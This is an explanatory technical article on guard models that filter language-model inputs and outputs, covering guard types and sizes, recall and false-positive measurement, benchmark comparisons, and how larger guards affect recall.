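# Guard model size and generator size in AI safety pipelines: recall, latency and GPU cost

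## Generators, guards and the quantities that trade off

Many AI products built on language models run at least two models for each request. The generator writes the answer that the user receives. The guard model, or guard, labels text as safe or unsafe, and the product's software withholds whatever the guard flags. Developers usually make the guard much smaller than the generator. In *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this pairing among the two dominant ways of using small models to make large ones safer. They argue that retraining a large model for safety is expensive and can damage its writing, whereas a developer can change the policy in a small separate model without changing the generator.

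The practice took its present form in December 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels both prompts and answers. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama Guard* that they chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 models mainly because it would be easier to use and cheaper to run.

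Builders of such systems now have a much wider choice of sizes. A larger guard may catch more unsafe text, but it also adds delay and takes up more of the GPUs that run these models. *SoK*, a review by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), defines both quantities as differences. Extra delay is the response time with the guard minus the response time without it, and GPU overhead is the same difference in peak memory.

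### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, an example from Inan and colleagues. The question goes first to an input guard, which receives it together with a policy, a numbered list of forbidden kinds of content. The guard returns either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the categories that the text violates. The tiger question is safe, so the software passes it to the generator.

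The generator receives the prompt and returns an answer, which in the example tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. An output guard receives the question and the answer together and labels the answer. Here it returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning, and the software sends the user a stock refusal instead of the generator's text. One model can judge both prompts and answers. Llama Guard switches between the two when the wording of its instructions changes.

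A developer can also install only one of the two checks. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the documentation for a 2025 successor to Llama Guard, input filtering stops unsafe material before the generator responds. Output filtering gives the generator a chance to handle a bad prompt well, for instance by declining, and the user loses the answer only if the guard flags it. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

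Most output guards check an answer only after it is complete. A streaming guard checks the answer while the generator is still writing it, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a more recent one with 0.8 billion parameters.

### Kinds of guard

The commonest kind of guard is itself a language model that writes its verdict. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write one token after another. Llama Guard's first token is always "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability that the model gives to that token doubles as a score. Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral, shortens the procedure further. The operator supplies a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and the software reads off the model's raw scores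 for "yes" and "no" at a single position. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the formula that turns them into one number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two raw scores, and the guard flags the text when s reaches 0.5.

Other guards generate much more text. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a conclusion. OpenAI recommends it when policies change quickly, when the content is too nuanced for small classifiers, or when a well-explained label matters more than delay. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of guards for AI agents that can either write an analysis for auditors or classify live traffic in one pass without generating text.

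An encoder outputs a score for each label instead of generating text. It processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind with 0.3 billion parameters. The encoder receives the names of the possible labels along with the text, and a small network then scores every label in parallel. The labels cover safety, refusals, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Fixed rules combine the scores, and a prompt assigned to a category of harm counts as unsafe even if its safety score indicates that it is safe.

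Zaratiana and colleagues argue that a guard's task is essentially classification, so using billions of parameters and generating text token by token is wasteful. OpenAI would answer that a reasoning guard can apply a policy it wasn't trained on. But OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the generator's activations, the internal numbers the generator computes as it processes a prompt, instead of processing the text itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the generator produces these numbers anyway, so the only added computation is the probe itself, while checking everything with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. Google now runs such probes on its Gemini models.

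### How large current guards are

Parameter count is a convenient measure of model size because memory use and arithmetic per token both tend to grow with it, but it can mislead. Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists OpenAI's smaller safeguard model at 21 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active. The model needs memory for all 21 billion, but its arithmetic per token is closer to that of a much smaller model.

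The smallest guards in the range are the two encoders in Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. They flag only prompts that try to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, and they read at most 512 tokens at a time.

| Guard | Year | Parameters | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 2025 | 22 million, 86 million | Encoder, prompts only | Meta |
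| GLiGuard | 2026 | 0.3 billion | Encoder | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Language model; also a streaming version | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| SingGuard-NSFA | 2026 | 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion | Language model, two modes | Help Net Security |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | Language model, one-token verdict | *Shieldstral* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Language model | Meta |
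| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 and 120 billion | Language model that reasons first | OpenAI |

Several developers offer guard models in more than one size and promote the choice as a feature. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends its 0.8-billion-parameter model for checking every request where speed and memory matter most, and its 4-billion-parameter model where some extra delay is acceptable for better recall on ambiguous or adversarial prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares guards ranging from 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters.

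### Counting a guard's errors

A guard can fail by passing something unsafe or by flagging something safe. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are truly unsafe and 900 truly safe, and suppose that a guard produces these counts:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix, and the usual measures all come out of it.

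- Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that the guard wrongly flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of items that are unsafe, which is 10% here. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, the same guard with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 14%, because there would be far more safe answers to flag by mistake for each unsafe one. F1 would also drop.

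All four measures also change with the threshold, the score above which the guard flags an item. Suppose the operator lowers it and the guard now flags 90 of the unsafe answers and 135 of the safe ones. Recall rises to 90%, but the false positive rate triples to 15% and F1 falls to 0.55. Whether the new threshold is worse overall depends on how harmful a missed unsafe answer is compared with a needless refusal, which F1 does not take into account.

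Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). This choice can greatly change the F1 score of the same 8-billion-parameter model. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts, the model scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The order reverses because the line between safe and unsafe differs between the two test sets.

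A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English answers in an in-house test. At those rates, the guard would miss 31 unsafe answers and block 99 safe ones among the 1,000 answers above. For Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta reports recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, which is 97.5% for the 86-million-parameter version. Its predecessor, with the same number of parameters, had a recall of 21.2% at the same false positive rate. Meta attributes the gain to a change in the training objective.

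Recall also depends on the task as much as on the guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares prompt and answer classification at the same model size and finds answers harder on all three benchmarks that label both. On HarmBench the gap is small, with scores of 98.7 for prompts and 96.4 for answers. On WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, the scores are 95.9 and 71.9, because the harmful answers are hard to find among the responses.

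### The residual harm rate

What a user is exposed to depends on both models. Wang, Ji and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one in which the generator produces harmful content and the guard lets the exchange through, so both have to fail. Let u be the generator's unsafe rate, the share of its outputs that are unsafe, and let r be the recall of the output guard on those outputs. The guard misses a share 1 - r of them, which gives the residual harm rate, the share of all outputs that are unsafe and still reach the user:

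residual harm rate = u(1 - r)

If 2% of outputs are unsafe (u = 2%) and the guard catches 80% of them (r = 80%), the residual harm rate is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%. Out of a million outputs, 20,000 are unsafe, of which the guard blocks 16,000 and misses 4,000. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also blocks 49,000 of the 980,000 safe outputs, about three times the number of unsafe outputs it blocks.

According to the formula, halving u to 1% lowers the residual harm rate to 0.2%, and so does raising r from 80% to 90%. A builder could therefore spend on whichever model is cheaper to improve, provided that r stays the same when the generator changes. It may not, because recall is an average over the unsafe outputs that a guard receives, and a different generator produces different ones.

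When the Qwen Team collected training data, generators with safety training rarely produced unsafe answers, so the team took such answers from base models, which have not had that training. A guard may thus be trained on one kind of failure and then used to check a generator that fails less often and in different ways. If a better generator halved u from 2% to 1%, but its remaining failures were harder to spot and r fell from 80% to 60%, the residual harm rate would stay at 0.4%, because 0.02 × 0.20 and 0.01 × 0.40 are equal.

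## How guard recall is measured

The recall r in the residual harm formula comes from a test. A tester chooses a set of items, labels each one safe or unsafe, runs the guard on them, converts its output into verdicts (using a fixed threshold if the guard gives a score), and counts how many of the unsafe items the guard flagged. The choices made at each step can change the measured recall of a single guard by tens of percentage points.

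### From test items to a recall figure

For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* documents most of these steps. The benchmarking company worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards compared, but states that it did the analysis independently. It took 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. ToxicChat supplied 5,083, about 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest, a mixture of synthetic and human-written prompts, supplied 1,699. The other 450 came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts contain words often found in unsafe requests, so a guard that reacts to single words will block many of them.

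The benchmark uses the labels that came with its test sets, so recall depends on what the original annotators considered unsafe, and annotators disagree. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use 1,476 records of AI agents at work, each with a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differ for about 10% of the records. Such disagreement can change measured recall a lot, because the disputed items may be a large share of the unsafe ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are unsafe by both standards and another 100 only by the strict one, and a guard flags 90 of the undisputed items and 20 of the disputed ones. Its recall is 90% against the lenient labels and 55% (110 out of 200) against the strict ones.

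The tester then runs the guard, often with a written policy. Artificial Analysis used the built-in prompt formats of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. It wrote its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, with exemptions for news, fiction and prevention. It also wrote a guideline for ShieldGemma that was broader than the four categories Google advertises.

Such wording affects the verdicts. Weng and colleagues gave four small commercial models the same agent records under different versions of a policy. Switching from a strict to a lenient version changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, as expected. But rewrites that human annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occur when the same prompt runs twice. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, equivalent rewrites changed no more verdicts than repeat runs did. Some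 older models also varied between repeat runs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found changes of 3.1% to 5.7% between identical runs for three of the eleven models they tested, and almost none for the rest.

Guards answer in different formats, such as "yes", "harmful" or structured text. The tester's software has to convert every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", including Qwen3Guard's "controversial".

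Tests also differ in how they score results. OpenAI's internal evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. The resulting accuracy is not comparable with any recall figure. Artificial Analysis's headline figure is the F1 score averaged with equal weight over its three test sets, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

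Artificial Analysis's plot of recall against specificity, the share of safe items that a guard allows (one minus the false positive rate), is more useful for choosing a guard. A guard above and to the right of another on this plot misses fewer unsafe items and flags fewer safe ones on that test set. Often, though, one guard has higher recall and the other has higher specificity. In that case the plot doesn't show which is the better detector, because the guard with higher recall may just have a lower threshold. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and specificity for consumer chat and creative tools.

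### Fourteen guards on 79,331 prompts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open guards, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 prompts. Of these prompts, 43,393 count as unsafe and 35,938 as safe. They rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm.

The table below adds the false positive rate, which they do not list. It follows from the recall and precision that they report, where U is the number of unsafe items and S the number of safe ones:

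false positive rate = recall × (U / S) × (1 - precision) / precision

| Rank | Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| 3 | WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| 4 | MD-Judge | 7 billion | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| 5 | Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
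| 6 | DynaGuard | 8 billion | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
| 7 | DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| 8 | EthicalEye | 270 million | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
| 9 | PoliteGuard | 110 million | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| 10 | GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| 11 | ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| 12 | Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| 13 | GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
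| 14 | MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Qwen Guard here is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and Llama Guard is Llama Guard 4. The two largest guards rank near the bottom, and Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not safer.

The last column shows that Qwen Guard, which has the highest recall, also flags almost half of the safe prompts. Its published confusion matrix gives the same figure as the formula, since 45.3% of all items are safe and 20.9% are safe but flagged, for a false positive rate of 20.9 / 45.3 = 46%. Suppose that 1% of a product's prompts were unsafe and the guard's recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would flag 84 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 4,550 of the 9,900 safe ones. Its precision would be about 2%, which is too low for almost any product.

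### What the ranking depends on

Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, the guard's recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8%, which would put it tenth, and its precision rose to 89.1%. By the formula above, its false positive rate fell from 46% to 7%.

This second setting allows a fairer comparison with the larger guards, because GPT-OSS Safeguard also has a false positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, Qwen Guard catches 46.8% of the unsafe prompts and GPT-OSS Safeguard catches 24.9%. Llama Guard catches 33.3% at a false positive rate of 11%. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, still beats both larger guards on this test set, but its recall is 1.9 times that of GPT-OSS Safeguard instead of the 3.4 times that Harsh and colleagues report.

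RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplies 73% of the unsafe items in the test set and all the safe ones. Its labels come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the prompt and its continuation, and they called the item unsafe if any average exceeded 0.5. But the guards received only the prompt, so a mild prompt with a toxic continuation can count as an unsafe item that the guard missed.

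The safe items are also unusually hard, because about 79% of them score between 0.3 and 0.5, close to the cut-off. Harsh and colleagues report that only 7,479 of the 35,938 would remain safe at a stricter cut-off of 0.3. A guard would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the 2% precision above is best read as an illustration of how prevalence affects precision. Moving the cut-off also changes a guard's measured recall, even though its verdicts stay the same. As the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rises from 71% to 92% and its precision falls from 97% to 34%. The top three guards keep the same order throughout.

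The larger guards perform quite differently on the other three sources, which contain only unsafe items. Llama Guard catches 92% of the prompts from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, two sets of plainly harmful requests. It catches 63% of those from BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled, and only 22% of the unsafe ones from RealToxicityPrompts. Its overall recall is 33%, mostly because RealToxicityPrompts supplies so many of the items. If each source counted equally, Llama Guard's recall would be 68%. Qwen Guard's would be 82%, behind five other guards, because it catches only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts. However, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, audited HarmBench and StrongREJECT by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm.

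Recall also varies a great deal between kinds of harm.

| Guard | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Hate speech | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 98% | 98% | 89% | 78% | 76% | 73% |
| Nemotron Safety | 96% | 93% | 71% | 76% | 85% | 61% |
| EthicalEye | 19% | 42% | 48% | 90% | 92% | 44% |
| Llama Guard | 81% | 82% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 37% | 61% | 34% | 23% | 9% | 11% |

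Some of these gaps reflect policy more than ability. Nemotron Safety's standard prompt lists harassment, threats and profanity as forbidden categories. Llama Guard's 14 categories don't include profanity, so its policy treats a rude but otherwise harmless prompt as safe, and the test counts that verdict as a miss. By contrast, EthicalEye, a small encoder, has the best recall of all 14 guards on profanity and harassment but very poor recall on violence. A builder who needs to stop instructions for violence learns little from an overall recall figure that gives heavy weight to insults.

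### The correlation between size and recall

Harsh and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the logarithm of parameter count and recall, and found r = 0.21 (p = 0.48), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If size and recall were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about half of samples this size. They refer to an "inverse correlation" in their discussion, but r is positive, so the guards with more parameters had slightly higher recall on average.

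Fourteen guards are too few to show that size has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about -0.36 to 0.67, which includes a fairly strong positive relation. With 14 points, r would have to exceed roughly 0.53 to be significant in the usual test. The sign of r also depends on one guard, MetaHateBERT, a 110-million-parameter hate speech classifier that the benchmark also scores on violence, self-harm and health misinformation. Without it, r is about -0.13. The inputs also contain a small error, since DynaGuard is entered as an 8-billion-parameter model although the appendix names the 4-billion version.

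The main difficulty is that these guards also differ in training data, policy and threshold, and a larger sample would not solve this. Comparisons within one model family are better evidence about size because most of these factors stay the same. Harsh and colleagues suggest that developers may give larger models more conservative thresholds. If so, a ranking by recall partly measures how cautious each developer was about false alarms.

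### Comparing guards at a fixed false positive rate

To compare recall fairly, testers set every guard to the same false positive rate. They first run each guard on a large set of safe items and sort the scores. For a false positive rate of 1%, the guard's threshold is the score that only 1% of safe items exceed. They then keep that threshold fixed and measure recall as the share of unsafe items that score above it.

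Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this for four guards using 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The unsafe items were 647 harmful requests, each in several wordings. The table shows recall for a wording that states the aim plainly and one that only implies it.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall, plain wording | Recall, indirect wording |
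|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 74% | 59% |

The largest guard, which is much bigger than the other three, has the lowest recall on plain requests and the highest on indirect ones. All four have the same false positive rate, so a difference in how readily they flag requests can't explain this. Which guard has the highest recall therefore depends on the test items, even when the same rule sets every guard's threshold. The indirect requests may matter more in practice, since the generator that Karne tested answered many more of them.

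Many papers instead summarise a guard by its AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. Because the area covers all false positive rates, including those too high for any product, AUROC can be high even when recall at a usable threshold is poor. In Karne's test, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but caught 54% of them. Harsh and colleagues also report an AUROC, but theirs matches the unweighted average of recall and specificity, which is the result when AUROC is calculated from yes/no verdicts without scores. Nemotron Safety ranks first on that measure and Qwen Guard seventh.

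A threshold set for a given false positive rate only achieves that rate on traffic similar to the prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for detectors that use a generator's internal activations, aiming for a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions. They then measured the actual rate on real user prompts from ToxicChat. For one detector, it was between 12% and 27%, depending on the generator. Curated instructions are tidier than what people type into a chatbot, so the detector gives them lower scores. The number of safe prompts also matters. With 200, a 1% threshold depends on the two highest scores, whereas with Karne's 10,000, 100 scores are above the threshold.

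*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) warns against treating a guard's score as the probability that an item is unsafe, which is the assumption behind using 0.5 as the threshold. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in its tests, but their confidence poorly matched how often they were right, and Qwen3Guard was often wrong with a confidence above 90%. Setting the threshold from a sample of safe items avoids part of the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The guard will still miss unsafe items that it confidently scores as safe, because their scores are far below any threshold a builder would choose.

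### Sampling error and paired comparison

Recall is a proportion, so its uncertainty depends on the number of unsafe items in the test. The safe items, however many there are, add nothing to its precision. If a guard catches a share r of n unsafe items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 - r) / n)

If a guard's measured recall is 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88% with 100 unsafe items and from 77.5% to 82.5% with 1,000. Ten times as many items make the interval about a third as wide. With XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, the margin at the same recall is 5.5 points either way. With the 43,393 unsafe prompts of Harsh and colleagues, it is less than 0.5 points for every guard. Chance therefore explains almost none of the differences in their ranking, and the choice of sources and labels matters far more.

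The formula doesn't work when a guard catches everything. Qwen Guard flagged all 103 HarmBench prompts, so the formula would give an interval of zero width. When a guard misses none of n items, a common rule of thumb puts its true miss rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 103 prompts, that limit is about 3%, so the perfect score is compatible with a true recall of 97%.

Both methods assume that the items are independent. Test sets often contain many variants of one request, and a guard that misses one variant tends to miss the others. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in a published attack set all made the same request, and built a replacement with 850 different requests. Karne used several wordings of each request and calculated intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single prompts.

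Two guards are easier to tell apart when both run on the same items. Suppose that guard A catches 800 of 1,000 unsafe items and guard B catches 830. If each had run on its own separate sample, the difference of 3 points would have a margin of 3.4 points, and the tester could not say which guard was better. On shared items, the tester can sort the results like this:

| | B flags | B misses |
|---|---|---|
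| A flags | 770 | 30 |
| A misses | 60 | 140 |

The 910 items on which the guards agree don't help show which is better. Of the 90 on which they differ, B is right on 60 and A on 30. If the guards were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests (McNemar's test). Comparing the guards item by item shrinks the margin of error on the 3-point difference to about 1.9 points. The margin shrinks more when the guards agree more often, so the gain is usually largest for two sizes of one model trained on the same data.

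### Recall in live traffic

A test set can only approximate what users send, so operators want to measure the guard's recall in the running product. This is hard because nobody labels the items that the guard passes. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged items, but the unsafe items that the guard missed are in the much larger set of unflagged items.

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of all traffic and label it. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, the operator needs about 100,000 labels to find 100 unsafe outputs, and about a million to find 1,000. For a guard with 80% recall, the intervals above give a margin of error of 8 points with 100 unsafe outputs and 2.5 points with 1,000.

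Auditing only the unflagged outputs doesn't help much by itself. For example, a product might generate 10 million outputs a day, 10,000 of them unsafe, and use a guard with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The guard would flag about 108,000 outputs and pass about 9.9 million, including 2,000 unsafe ones. About one in 5,000 unflagged outputs would be unsafe, so a random audit of 10,000 would find about two.

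Stratified sampling does better. The operator divides the traffic into groups by the guard's score, labels a larger fraction of the groups in which unsafe outputs are likely, and then weights each finding by the number of outputs it stands for. If the operator labels one output in 20 from a group, each unsafe output found there counts as 20. Recall is then the weighted number of unsafe outputs that the guard flagged, divided by the weighted number of all unsafe outputs. Here is how the product above might spend 32,000 labels:

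| Group | Outputs | Unsafe (unknown to the operator) | Labels | Unsafe found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 107,900 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 148 | 54 |
| Passed, score near the threshold | 200,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 75 | 20 |
| Passed, low score | 9,692,100 | 500 | 20,000 | 1 | 485 |

The estimated recall is 80%, close to the true value. The low-score group is still a problem because each unsafe output found there adds 485 misses to the estimate. Finding none in that group would have given an estimate of 84%, and finding three would have given 73%. Stratification works well for unsafe outputs that score just below the guard's threshold, but it is weakest for those the guard scores as clearly safe. A score from a second, different model helps with these.

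Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied a refinement at Amazon. Within each group, they also sample more of the items that look most likely to be errors, then use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. They estimated overall error rates, which are also hard to measure because errors are rare. On one image task with 100 labels, the method cut mean squared error by a factor of about nine compared with random sampling. The reduction was often much smaller on other tasks, in one case a factor of 1.4, and the paper shows that it can disappear if the score used to identify likely errors is misleading enough.

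*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling of this kind at Pinterest, which has used it every day for over a year. The system samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added so that every post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, and people check a subsample. At the same labelling budget, the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, however, giving the score too much influence by raising it to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

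Pinterest has published work on prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, but keeps the absolute levels confidential. The sample used to estimate prevalence would also give a guard's recall if the operator recorded the guard's verdict on every sampled item. Meta also estimates prevalence from samples and reports 95% intervals, but for very rare violations it can give only an upper limit.

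At such low prevalence, errors by the labeller become as serious as errors by the guard. Dobi and colleagues work through the case of 0.1% prevalence and a labeller that wrongly marks only 0.1% of safe items as unsafe. Out of a million items, 1,000 are truly unsafe and the labeller adds another 999 by mistake, so half of the supposed violations are false. This would wreck an estimate of recall. If the guard catches 80% of the truly unsafe items and flags 5% of the others, the operator will count 850 catches among 1,999 "unsafe" items and conclude that recall is about 43%. For prevalence there is a standard correction, where f is the labeller's false positive rate and s its recall:

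true prevalence = (measured prevalence - f) / (s - f)

The practical way to measure recall is to have experts review every sampled item that the labeller marks as unsafe, which is affordable because there are few such items.

Developers of deployed guards more often publish numbers that are easier to measure than recall, such as the share of traffic flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's guard system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that ran in the background, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. A low flag rate limits how many harmless requests the system can disturb, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones it would miss.

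OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports guard recall for a deployed image generator, which has one guard layer for prompts and another for images. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and recorded what each layer would have blocked, without blocking it. A separate grader model judged each resulting image ten times, and the consensus became the label. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images violated policy. The image layer caught 87.3% of these, the prompt layer caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1% (658). In the mode where the model reasons first, violations were so rare that OpenAI ran the prompts several times to collect enough of them. The two layers together caught 87.5% (406 of 464). The formula above gives margins of about 1.5 and 3 percentage points for the two combined figures, although the second is too narrow because repeated prompts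 are not independent. OpenAI cautions that the prompts do not represent ordinary use, so recall on everyday traffic could be higher or lower.

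## What more parameters do for recall

When guard models in the same family are trained the same way, the larger model usually scores higher. The gain is only one or two points of F1 on ordinary English prompts, but it is much larger on some harder inputs. Most developers report F1 for each size but not recall, so part of the gain may come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses.

Differences in data, policy and threshold complicate both the ranking by Harsh and colleagues and any claim that a small guard beats another maker's model seven or ten times its size. Comparisons within a model family largely avoid these differences.

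### Sizes within one family

Google's ShieldGemma (2024) was an early family in three sizes, but newer families give better evidence. Each Qwen3Guard model starts from the Qwen3 model of the same size, and all sizes are trained in the same way on the same 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. The two HaloGuard 1.0 models share 1.23 million training prompts. PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, was trained on 1.91 million pairs of prompts and answers at both of its sizes. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3Guard models further to also judge conversations and the logs of AI agents.

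The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. ATBench consists of long logs of agents using tools. Every item in the last two tests comes with a policy.

| Family | Test | 0.5 to 0.8 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
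| Qwen3Guard | Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | English prompts | 90.9 | 92.1 | no model |
| PolyGuard | TRACE, prompts | 83.5 | no model | 91.2 |
| PolyGuard | TRACE, reasoning traces | 65.9 | no model | 82.6 |
| PolyGuard | TRACE, final answers | 68.7 | no model | 84.2 |
| UniGuard | ATBench | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| UniGuard | PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
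| UniGuard | DynaBench | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Qwen3Guard makes most of its gain by 4 billion parameters. On English prompts, the step to 8 billion may add even less than it appears to, because the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives two WildGuardTest scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, 85.6 and 88.4. With the higher score, that model's average would be 89.7. A later test suggests the same. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) reran the two smaller Qwen3Guard models and got averages of 88.1 and 89.9. Their report, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, promotes their own chip design.

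The Qwen Team tabulates no recall for unsafe content, but some of its test sets allow a calculation. The HarmBench prompts are all unsafe, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on them. Precision is then 100%, and F1 depends only on recall r:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 - F1)

In loose mode, where "controversial" counts as safe, recall on these prompts is about 92%, 98% and 97% for the three sizes. In strict mode it is 97%, 100% and 100%. The residual harm rate depends on the share of prompts missed, which in loose mode falls from 7.5% to 1.6% when the model grows from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

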